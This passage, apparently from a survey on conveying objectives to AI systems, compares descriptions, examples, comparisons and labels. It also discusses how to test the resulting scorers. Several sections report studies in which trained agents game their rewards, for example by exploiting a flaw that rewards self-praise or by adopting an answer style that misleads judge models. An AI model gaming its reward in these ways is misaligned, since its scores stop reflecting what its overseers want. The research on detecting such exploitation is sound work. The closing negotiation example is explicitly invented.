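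The gap may be a little exaggerated, because the wording that scores best on a set of test cases does so partly by luck. The models are also old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to phrasing. A person who revises a description reads the mistakes and changes what the text means, rather than just choosing among paraphrases. One mistake can be enough to reveal a missing exception.

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision about the method. They also suggest that prompts have seemed to be worth so many training examples partly because researchers used many examples to tune them.

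Trained models require the same hidden effort. When the researchers used 32 labelled cases to choose two training settings for a small fine-tuned model, they did no better than picking the settings at random. They tentatively estimated that choosing reliably better settings would take several thousand cases. With only a few dozen labels, it seems more sensible to accept standard settings and use every label for training.

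### Labels spent on testing

A person who conveys an objective by description, examples or labels also needs judged cases to check whether it worked. This applies equally to someone who builds a filter from three explained examples and someone who builds one from 130 labels. Participants using the labelling tool got through 133 comments in 15 minutes, and at that pace each judgment takes about seven seconds.

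| Work | Three explained examples | 130 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying them | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Judging 100 results while improving the prompt | 12 minutes | – |
| Judging 100 fresh comments as a test | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |

The total effort is the same, even though the counts are 3 and 130. The prompt would still take less effort if its writer got it right on the first attempt.

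The test comments have to be fresh. If she keeps revising the prompt until it handles a particular hundred comments, its score on those comments will be too high. But she can use the same test set for a description, a few-shot prompt and a trained model, as long as she only scores the finished versions on it.

Judging the test set before writing a prompt may also help a user discover what she objects to. In the study of three tools, the headline figure was that participants reached a good prompt in five minutes, but they had first judged 100 comments from the same videos, which would have taken about 12 minutes at seven seconds each. Someone who starts writing without that practice may need longer than five minutes.

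A hundred comments give only a rough estimate of the filter's accuracy. If it gets 80 of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many comments, or about 47 minutes of judging.

Measuring recall takes more effort when unwanted comments are rare. If 3 per cent of comments are hostile, she would have to judge nearly 1,200 random comments to collect 35, the average number in the YouTube study, and that would take over two hours. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using an automatic toxicity score to fill about half of their pool with comments that were likely to be toxic. This saves a lot of reading, but the pool will contain too few of the polite insults that the score misses, and those may be the comments that made her want her own filter.

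## Testing whether the objective holds in new situations

In the YouTube study, the test comments came from the same videos as the comments participants used to build their filters. A filter that does well on such a test might still fail on another channel, for a creator with different tastes, or once commenters learn to get round it. Each of these situations needs its own test. For the "versatile" negotiator, the tests might look like this.

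| Test | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind | New cases like the ones she judged | More negotiations over books, hats and balls |
| Changed setting | Cases that differ in something she doesn't care about | Negotiations over rent |
| New objective or user | Cases judged by a different standard | The same negotiations, scored for politeness |
| The agent's own cases | Whatever an agent does while it trains to score well | Negotiations from late in training |

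### How a score can pass the first test and fail the last

In the first three tests, somebody collects the cases without looking at the score. In the fourth, training reinforces whatever scores well, so any behaviour that the scorer wrongly rates highly becomes more common.

Suppose a scorer judges every negotiation correctly except those in which the agent announces that it is being flexible, which always get a "yes". If one ordinary negotiation in 200 includes such an announcement, the scorer is right at least 99.5 per cent of the time, and a random test of 100 negotiations has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no announcements (0.995¹⁰⁰). But over 10,000 training negotiations the agent will make about fifty announcements, and each earns a reward even if the agent kept repeating its offer, so training makes announcements more frequent. The agent may end up announcing its flexibility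 every time while repeating a single offer, which would make every score it receives wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, describes over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality, as measured by people or held-out tests, eventually falls. A statistical paper with the same title (2026) explains that a reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still fail, because optimization concentrates on the cases that the reward scores much too highly.

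Researchers often test whether the objective holds without hiring people to judge, using a large "gold" reward model in their place. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's judgements, train an agent on the smaller model, and check the agent against the gold model as training goes on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this method to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023. It also describes the usual precaution of penalizing the agent for moving too far from the starting model, which keeps it near the kind of cases the reward model was trained on.

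A judge can be more accurate on a fixed test and still be easier for agents to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared a judge fine-tuned to check maths answers with the model it was made from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), but agents learned to exploit it in all three training runs, compared with one of three for the original. The researchers had primed the agents to produce certain kinds of bad answer, so these rates don't show how often this would happen without priming. Kwon and colleagues' Versatile scorers were a milder case, in which scorers with similar labelling accuracy produced very different agents.

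### How many judged cases a test needs

The comment filter that was right 80 times out of 100 had a standard error of 4 percentage points. A score that agrees with the person on 90 cases out of 100 has a standard error of 3 points, so its 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 3, or about 6 points.

Comparing two methods takes many more cases, because both figures are uncertain. If the methods' true accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and each gets its own random sample, the number of cases each one needs is

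*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Telling 90 per cent from 85 per cent requires *n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases for each method. At seven seconds a comment, judging them takes almost 80 minutes per method.

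To check whether a method that needs only three examples comes within five points of a trained reward model, a user has to judge hundreds of cases, which would have been enough to train the reward model. The method saves her labelling only if she trusts evidence from similar objectives or accepts a rougher test. Such a test needs about 60 cases per method to distinguish one that scores 90 per cent from one that scores 70.

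Running two yes-or-no filters on the same comments also saves work if they tend to make the same mistakes. Where they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so she only has to judge the comments on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 9 per cent of comments, with the better filter right on 7 per cent and the worse one on 2 per cent. Then about 280 comments are enough to detect the five-point gap, and she judges only about 25 of them. She can't work out how accurate either filter is from those 25, though.

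All these figures apply only to test cases that were not used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt for rating code quality. Its ratings matched the reference ratings on 80 per cent of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9 per cent of all 54 cases, or about 41 per cent of the other 39. Part of the drop may come from the reference ratings, because people supplied only 15 of them and a model supplied the rest.

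### Preferences that fit the wrong feature

A larger test set doesn't help if every example in it shares a coincidental pattern with the training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of someone who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can fit every choice using colour alone, and then score a small red box above a large blue one.

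The researchers tested this in a simulator, where a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the robot had to push or place it. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the right clip. These are the results for models that worked from images.

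| Training | Pull, same colours | Pull, colours swapped | Pick up, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on that task only | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| Comparisons on all four tasks | 100% | 59% | 53% |
| All four, reasons as an extra training target | 100% | 83% | 81% |
| All four, the paper's method (ReCouPLe) | 100% | 98% | 96% |

A score of 5 per cent is far worse than guessing, so the first model had almost certainly learned to rely on colour. Adding more cases with the original colours would never have revealed this. The score in the second row is better even without any reasons, presumably because colour predicts opposite things in different tasks.

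ReCouPLe adds a reason to each comparison, here "the cube is larger". It converts the clips, the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, then splits each clip's score into a part that lies in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Suppose the preferred clip scores 5, with 2 from size and 3 from the remainder, and the other clip scores 1, all from size. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses the total gap of 4, which already gives the correct choice a probability of 0.98, so training changes the scores little. ReCouPLe also trains the model to predict the choice from size alone. The size gap is only 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so training widens it. The strict version also penalises the squared gap in the remainder, 3² = 9, which pushes the contribution of other features, such as colour, towards zero.

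A harder test used background colour as the misleading feature, with four different reasons for one task and five for the other. After the colours were swapped, a less strict version of the method did best, scoring 79 and 90 per cent on the two tasks. Models trained on comparisons alone scored 23 and 11 per cent.

ReCouPLe can work when only some comparisons come with a reason. When the model used positions instead of images, its accuracy at picking up the swapped cubes was 82 per cent with a reason for every comparison and 78 per cent with a reason for one in four. An ordinary reward model scored 54 per cent on the same task. Doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91 per cent but barely helped the other methods, as one would expect if the extra comparisons contain the same ambiguity.

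The benefit didn't extend to pulling, where the strict version, again without images, scored slightly lower than training on all four tasks with no reasons (86 per cent against 91). The simulator also supplied every preference and reason, and the reasons were always relevant. A person may have no reason to offer, or may give a wrong one that steers the reward towards the wrong feature.

### Descriptions and examples in a changed setting

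A description can correct for a misleading feature in much the same way, if the scorer can use it. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to read a written principle before ranking answers. They gave it a principle that put correctness ahead of length and style, and tested it on a benchmark whose hard pairs each contain a correct, concise answer and a wrong but detailed, well-formatted one.

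RewardAnything was right on 89 per cent of the easy pairs and 84 per cent of the hard ones. Skywork-Reward, a reward model trained on fixed preferences, fell from 89 to 53 per cent, although the researchers gave it the same principle. It had apparently learned to reward length or polish, and its training hadn't taught it to follow instructions. GPT-3 also lost accuracy when Kwon and colleagues scrambled the matrix games, so describing an objective doesn't guarantee that a weaker model will apply it correctly in new situations.

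The closest controlled evidence on conveying an objective by examples is Lampinen and colleagues' comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. Besides the fictional celebrities, they used a hundred invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked about the reverse relation. They also used simple syllogisms and a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names. Models generally drew more of these inferences when the material was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it, though the advantage was smaller for the nonsense comparisons than for the celebrities.

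These tasks resemble objectives only loosely. If femp are more dangerous than glon, it follows logically that glon are less dangerous than femp, but whether someone who removes insults would also remove sarcasm depends on their taste. The researchers also put all or much of the training set in the prompt, which is very different from giving three judged negotiations. Their preliminary experiment on procedures is closer to applying an objective. A model learned a made-up operation on mathematical expressions and had to apply it to combinations of rules absent from the training set. Prompting did better there too, especially with few examples. Applying a standard to a new case is also a kind of procedure, so this result is mildly encouraging for few-shot prompts, but a person's standard is rarely as exact as a mathematical operation.

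### A new objective or a new user

Yu and colleagues also measured how well a written principle conveys a new objective. They tested RewardAnything on 50 principles that were not used in its training, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. The benchmark contains 1,002 rankings of answers written by ten language models.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Three reward models trained on fixed preferences | 63.0–71.4% |
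| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained from Qwen3-8B | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5% |

Learning to follow principles therefore raised a small model's accuracy by about ten points, and a large model could do as well with only a prompt. When the researchers removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy dropped to 67.4 per cent. The type of training also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave 62.3 per cent, which was worse than no training, and the researchers suggest that this model had memorized instead of learning to generalize.

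Four language models produced the reference rankings. One of them was GPT-4.1, so its own score may be inflated. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model applies a clear principle as other strong models would, so a high score doesn't show that the model would apply "hostile" as one particular person would.

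Reasons attached to preferences carry over to new tasks less well. *Causally Robust Reward Learning* trained models on 6,000 comparisons from three robot tasks and tested them on a fourth. Adding reasons raised accuracy from 55 per cent, which is close to guessing, to 63 or 66 per cent, depending on the version.

### When an agent trains against the score

Several teams have trained language models on scores from a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model judge applies to each answer. A rubric is a detailed description, so these experiments apply the fourth test to descriptions.

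In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. The judge during training was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models applied the same criteria to the same answers, but its scores were not used in training.

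Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and the stronger judge on 92 per cent. At regular intervals during training, the researchers looked at the criteria each judge had just begun to credit and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weaker judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger one. The gap between the judges was therefore nine points on ordinary answers but grew to more than forty on what the model was newly learning to do.

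A better judge can't apply a criterion that isn't in the rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged without one. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 per cent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers tended to score higher on the criteria that rewarded inclusion. The researchers didn't test whether different weights would solve the problem, and they ran each setup only once.

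In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to a judge's scoring so that they could watch it spread. They gave an answer a bonus whenever it had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

| Model | Instruction-following benchmark | Health benchmark |
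|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained on the plain score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with the bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of flaw and dataset, but not in the other two, perhaps because the feature was rare in its answers. Features that tended to accompany good answers spread earliest, at around step 70 in one case. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took until step 478 on one dataset. As with the red cube, the flaws that spread fastest are correlated with what the person wants, which presumably also makes them hard to notice in a test set.

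#### Trained reward models are exploitable too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, on about 164,000 labels from a gold judge. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge to a similar extent on a fixed test, but they had very different effects when used to train models. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges received higher and higher scores from them while their scores from the gold judge fell. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't solve the problem.

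Models trained on the reasoning judges scored very well with the gold judge, partly because they had learned a style of answer that misled it as well. The researchers found this by reading the answers. The same style also misled GPT-4.1, which a public benchmark uses as its judge. Agreement from a second model is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaves well, and somebody has to read what the agent produces.

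Ready-made reward models have similar weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a scorer. On average, the models rated the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, and some did worse than guessing on particular kinds of exploit.

#### Which kind of score holds up better

Opinions differ on whether written criteria are safer. *CARE* (2026) calls rubric rewards harder to game than a reward model's single number, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that spelling out criteria leaves less room for exploitation. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that agents exploit both rubrics and reward models.

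*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison between checklists and reward models. The specialised reward models scored much higher on a standard test of reward models, but were generally worse for training other models. The results varied by benchmark, and on one a trained reward model beat checklists by a large margin. A language model wrote the criteria, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a person leaves some out.

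None of these studies compares all three channels by training agents with each for the same objective, and none tests a reward based on a few examples that a person has judged. Kwon and colleagues did train agents on such a reward, but their negotiators chose from a handful of coded moves, which gave them few ways to exploit it. The evidence supports testing any score against the agent it trains, but doesn't establish which channel is safest.

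#### Running the fourth test

The person can run a small version of this test herself. She saves the agent's behaviour early and late in training, takes 60 of the highest-scoring cases from each point, mixes them and judges them without looking at the scores. By the earlier arithmetic, 60 cases from each point are enough to detect a fall in her approval from 90 to 70 per cent. If her approval fell while the score rose, the agent is probably exploiting the score, and the earlier version is the better one to keep.

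She can also make exploitation harder. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the agent never trains for long on the same criteria. Dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. If she uses a reward model, she can label the agent's latest behaviour, retrain and repeat, much as Christiano and colleagues did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model and found that over-optimization shrank over successive rounds but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

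## Choosing a channel and combining channels

A test can show that a score has failed, but the person still has to decide what to supply next. The right choice depends on what the learner is missing, so more of the same may not help. If a comment filter misses polite threats because none of its examples contained one, another hundred labelled insults won't fix it.

| What is missing | How she can tell | What to supply | Sign that the choice was wrong |
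|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a concept the model already knows | She can state her test, and other people would apply it the same way | A description | A rival definition leaves the verdicts unchanged |
| A boundary she feels but can't state | She judges cases quickly but struggles to say why | Contrasting examples, with reasons where she has them | Reversing the labels changes few verdicts, or the errors all fit a simpler rule |
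| A balance between goals | Her answer is "it depends how much" | Comparisons | She would reject both options in most pairs |
| Cases she hasn't thought of | Her description feels complete, but real outputs surprise her | Answers to questions from the model | The model predicts all her answers, yet real outputs still surprise her |

No experiment compares all four remedies on the same objective, so this procedure combines findings from separate studies. She can work down the rows in order, because a description is quick to write and the later rows deal with what the description leaves unspecified.

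The person setting the objective should start with a description, because a name alone can convey a good deal, as it did in Kwon and colleagues' matrix games. If the model doesn't apply a rival definition, she should move on to examples.

When someone can't state a boundary, Tong and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-chosen cases work better than many ambiguous ones. In the YouTube study, people with only an intuitive sense of what to remove found judging cases easiest.

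Comparisons are well suited to conveying how much each goal matters relative to the others, which people and models found hard to write down in the lunar lander and EARS experiments. If the person comparing keeps wanting to reject both options, the objective is missing a limit on what is acceptable rather than a weighting of goals.

A model's questions can raise points the person didn't foresee, as participants in Li and colleagues' study reported. If the model predicts all her answers, she will probably learn more from reading a batch of real outputs.

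### How people teach each other

Experiments on human teaching help explain the first two rows. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around the screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the points. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or demonstrated by replaying the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to state the value of all eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow.

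The first experiment, with 208 pairs, varied the difficulty of the rule. In the easiest version, a single feature determined an object's value, so all blue objects might be good. A harder rule could make solid pink and hollow blue objects good, so neither colour nor fill was enough by itself. Learners did better overall with language than with demonstration, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045). For instance, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

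The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why language had worked by hiding colour, shape and fill from some teachers, who could see only which objects were good. This made teaching by chat much worse, even though these teachers wrote more, but had little effect on demonstrations. Only chat teachers who could see the features taught the harder of the experiment's two rules well. Language therefore beat demonstration when the rule combined several features and the teacher could name them.

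Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, an earlier paper, used a similar game in which the best possible score was 186. The learners' average scores were:

| | Teacher saw the features | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the features was worth nothing on average.

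A person with a vague objective is much like the teacher who saw only the values. She knows which comments she wants to remove, but not which features make her want to. Judging cases might help her even if writing a longer description doesn't. Once she has identified the features, she should describe them.

Examples also shift work from the teacher to the learner. With the harder rule, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. A model learning from a few examples has to make the same difficult inference.

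The comparison is limited because the learners were people and the rules were exact combinations of features, which a vague objective may not be. Judged examples can also be more informative than these demonstrations were, because they can include near misses that show what to avoid. Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment simply achieved the highest possible score. Simulations with artificial agents in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) produced a related pattern, in which demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language overtook it as tasks became harder.

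People can combine descriptions with examples. Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues had teachers convey visual categories through words, examples or both. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the work, *Sharing visual categories through language*, words and examples were equally effective when teachers could supply as much as they wanted, and the two together gave the best results. When teachers could supply only a little, words were more reliable. *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* offers a model of why the two might complement each other, in which words set rough limits on a category and examples adjust the boundary. The paper assumes this division of labour, but the model suggests a sensible order, with people describing the category first and then judging cases near the edge of the description.

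### Asking only about what earlier teaching missed

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by moving the arm through the task by hand. She concentrates on keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop, and pays little attention to how close the mug gets to a person at the table. The robot may infer that distance from the person doesn't matter, or even that closeness is good.

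Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, find such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature varies more when the teacher neglects it than when she controls it carefully. But she may neglect a feature because it is irrelevant, so a language model first removes features that people wouldn't normally care about in that task.

In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this diagnosis to choose pairwise comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner starts with a belief about each weight, represented as a bell curve with a centre and a width. They call their version of this starting belief an informed prior, and it treats three groups of features differently.

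| Feature | Centre of the belief | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well (laptop) | The demonstrations' estimate | The demonstrations' estimate |
| Taught poorly (person) | Zero | None, so every weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant (an apple on the table) | Zero | Higher the more likely the feature is to be irrelevant |

Without these changes, the learner might start by assuming that being close to the person is good, and need several answers to correct that. The changes also improve the questions. The program picks the pair of movements whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about distance from the person, it tends to pick movements that differ in distance.

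#### Telling the user what to look at

In the second part of the method, before the comparisons, the system names the poorly taught features and asks the user to focus on them. The paper calls this message an explanation. The learner then interprets the user's answers as if no other feature had affected them.

Suppose she prefers a movement that keeps the mug further from the person but brings it closer to the laptop. Without the message, her answer is evidence that the person matters more than the laptop. If the message is included, her answer shows only that distance from the person is good. The message makes each question simpler, but it removes information about the balance between goals, and learning that balance is often the reason for using comparisons.

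This loss appeared in the simulations. When the initial teaching had missed only one feature, rewards learned with the message improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant in the later user study wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest widening the user's attention as the gaps close, but they haven't tested when to do it. Someone using the idea by hand could ask a few focused questions first, then drop the instruction and ask about trade-offs.

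#### Results in simulation and with people

In the simulations, the researchers evaluated each learned reward by taking the 20 movements that scored highest under it and measuring how good they were under the true reward. They compared the informed prior with ordinary active learning, which also picks informative questions but starts from the uncorrected demonstrations. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and missing features, the informed prior did 13.0 per cent better after five questions and 11.3 per cent better after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one combination, where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and the demonstrations did not account for the utensil's distance from a person or whether it pointed at them.

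A version that only played down the irrelevant features did better than ordinary active learning but not as well as the full method. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly suggested. But if a well-taught feature is misdiagnosed as poorly taught, the same step throws away good information.

Twelve people then tried all four versions, with and without the informed prior and with and without the message. With each version, they answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The prior and the message both significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other. The message also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload, but participants' rankings of the four versions showed no clear favourite.

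The study doesn't test the whole process with a vague objective, because the researchers told participants what the robot should do and gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features. It shows that people can fill a known gap efficiently when they know what they want.

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering comparisons with that of giving new demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who answered comparisons after reading the message rated physical demand at 3.8, while people who had moved a robot arm by hand rated it at 31.7. The second rating comes from a separate group of twelve people in the earlier study, where an average demonstration took 15 to 17 seconds. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Only the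 reduction in physical effort is clear, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit for a comment filter.

Before participants in the earlier study gave new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, acted out what it had learned so far, or named the feature it needed help with. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward on average. People who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified what it had failed to learn. Naming the feature helped only when the learner gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature. When it treated old and new demonstrations alike, the reward got slightly worse. By analogy, someone who adds examples to a prompt to correct the model's tone should probably say that those examples are about tone.

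### Turning choices into words the person can edit

Users can correct reasons that the system proposes, rather than attach a reason to each comparison as they did in the work on misleading colours. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) take this approach in *From Weights to Words*, first preparing a list of possible reasons for a whole domain, such as films.

1. A language model looks at many pairs of films and writes reasons for choosing each one.
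2. It condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions. "Emotional depth", for example, runs from emotionally neutral to highly emotional.
3. It judges which film in a pair has more of each quality, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores.
4. A regression links each dimension to the film's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its description to the computer.

One person's choices then have to determine ten weights instead of 4,096. The names also let her see what the system is inferring. After each choice, the program shows the three dimensions on which the two films differ most, with a guess at her taste on each. Suppose she chooses a thriller for its lead actor, and the program suggests that she loves suspense. In one version she can remove that statement, and in another she can move it along a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

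The final weights, θ, are the ones that minimise

misfit to her choices + (λ ÷ 2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ ÷ 2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ is the set of weights implied by her edits, λ discourages large weights, and μ sets how strongly her edits affect the result. When μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

#### What the names and the edits added

In a test of this, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each addition changed prediction accuracy on choices not used in the fitting.

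| Addition | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions in place of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus keeping or removing each statement | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Named dimensions, plus moving each statement along the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The second and third rows show the gain over named dimensions without edits. The −0.7 is indistinguishable from no change.

Random dimensions are a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the ten directions along which the options vary most, which can be found without a language model. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and choices in dilemmas somewhat less well. For films, then, the main advantage of named dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

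In every test, people preferred a summary of their taste that took account of their edits to one that didn't. They did so even in the films test in which they could only keep or remove statements, although those edits didn't improve predictions at all. A user's approval of a written summary is therefore no substitute for testing it on new choices.

The edits helped most when there were few choices to learn from, and less as choices accumulated. The median session took 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, including practice and the final ratings, so the method suits someone with little time. The best value of μ differed between the two domains, and the value used in the live sessions gave the edits too much influence, so a new domain would need a small pilot to set μ.

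Negotiation messages may also be harder to summarise than films. The researchers prepared 15 dimensions for answers written by language models, which are closer to such messages, but didn't test these dimensions with people. They captured only 6 per cent of the variation between answers, while the dimensions for films and dilemmas captured about 15 per cent.

### Thirty minutes on a "firm but polite" negotiator

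The messages, verdicts, times and scores in this example are invented. A bakery owner wants an agent to negotiate flour prices by email. A language model prompted with her instructions will score the agent's messages. She paid £18 a sack last year, the supplier now wants £21, and she has half an hour.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Write the description | 4 | 4 |
| Settle disagreements between readings | 5 | 9 |
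| Judge six cases, with reasons | 5 | 14 |
| Answer ten comparisons | 4 | 18 |
| Test on 20 held-out cases | 10 | 28 |
| Decide whether to stop | 2 | 30 |

**Description (4 minutes).** She writes: "Be firm but polite. Firm means that you don't raise an offer unless the supplier gives something in return. Polite means that you never insult, threaten or mock the supplier."

**Disagreements (5 minutes).** A model proposes pairs of readings that both fit her text, and for each pair it gives a message on which the two readings differ. One message, "If you can't do £18, we'll buy elsewhere," is a threat on one reading and information on the other. She decides to allow it when it is true, and adds a sentence to her text saying so. Another case is whether the agent may raise its offer because the supplier's mill has flooded. She can't decide, so she tells the agent to refer such cases to her. A third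 is how hard the agent should press when the supplier is losing patience. That is a question of balance, so she leaves it for the comparisons.

**Six cases (5 minutes).** She picks messages that are close to one another but get different verdicts.

| Message | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for the quote. We can pay £18, as before." | yes | Holds the price and is courteous |
| "Thank you for the quote. We can pay £19, if that's easier." | no | Gives away a pound for nothing |
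| "We can pay £19 if you deliver on Mondays." | yes | Gets something for the pound |
| "£18. Take it or leave it." | no | Dismisses the supplier |
| "£18 is our limit. Thank you." | yes | Brief but not dismissive |
| "So sorry to be a nuisance, but could we possibly stay at £18?" | no | Apologises for asking |

The first two messages rule out "any message that says thank you is fine". The fourth and fifth have six words each, so length can't explain her verdicts. The sixth shows that her description was incomplete because it defined firmness only in terms of price, so she adds "Don't apologise for asking."

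She now answers ten comparisons, which take four minutes. Each asks whether she would rather save some money on each sack and annoy the supplier, or pay the extra and keep him content. She assumes his goodwill is worth between nothing and £1.60 a sack. Each of the first five answers halves this range, and she then answers the same five questions again in a different order.

| Extra cost per sack | First answer | Second answer |
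|---|---|---|
| 80p | save the money | save the money |
| 40p | keep him content | keep him content |
| 60p | keep him content | save the money |
| 70p | save the money | save the money |
| 65p | save the money | save the money |

Her first answers put the value between 60p and 65p, but she changed her mind at 60p, so a safer range is 40p to 65p. She adds, "Stop pressing if another round would annoy the supplier and save less than about 50p a sack." Ten comparisons are enough to roughly estimate a single weight, though far too few to train a reward model from scratch.

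**Test (10 minutes).** She judges 20 short exchanges that she hasn't seen before, without seeing the model's verdicts. Ten are ordinary exchanges from her old emails. A second model wrote the other ten as hard cases, on which the rival readings should give different verdicts. The prompted model agrees with her on all ten ordinary cases and seven of the hard ones.

In two of the three errors, the agent politely repeats its offer and ignores a question about payment dates. The model accepted this, but she finds it rude. She had never thought of that case, so she adds the sentence "Answer the supplier's questions before repeating an offer." She had hesitated over the third error herself, so she leaves it alone. She has no fresh cases left to test the new sentence on.

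She takes two minutes to decide whether to keep working. Suppose she has 40 negotiations a year and each mistake takes five minutes to correct. Another half hour of work that lowered the error rate from 15 to 10 per cent would save 0.05 × 40 × 5 = 10 minutes a year, so she would need three years to recover the time. She therefore stops, provided that she reads each email before it goes out. Her corrections to those emails will give her new test cases with almost no extra effort.

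She should continue if the agent will send emails unsupervised and one rude message could lose her a supplier. Ten correct verdicts out of ten don't rule out an error rate of about 26 per cent, because a model that is wrong that often still has a 5 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that the error rate on ordinary cases is below 5 per cent, she would need 59 correct verdicts in a row, which would take another half hour of judging.
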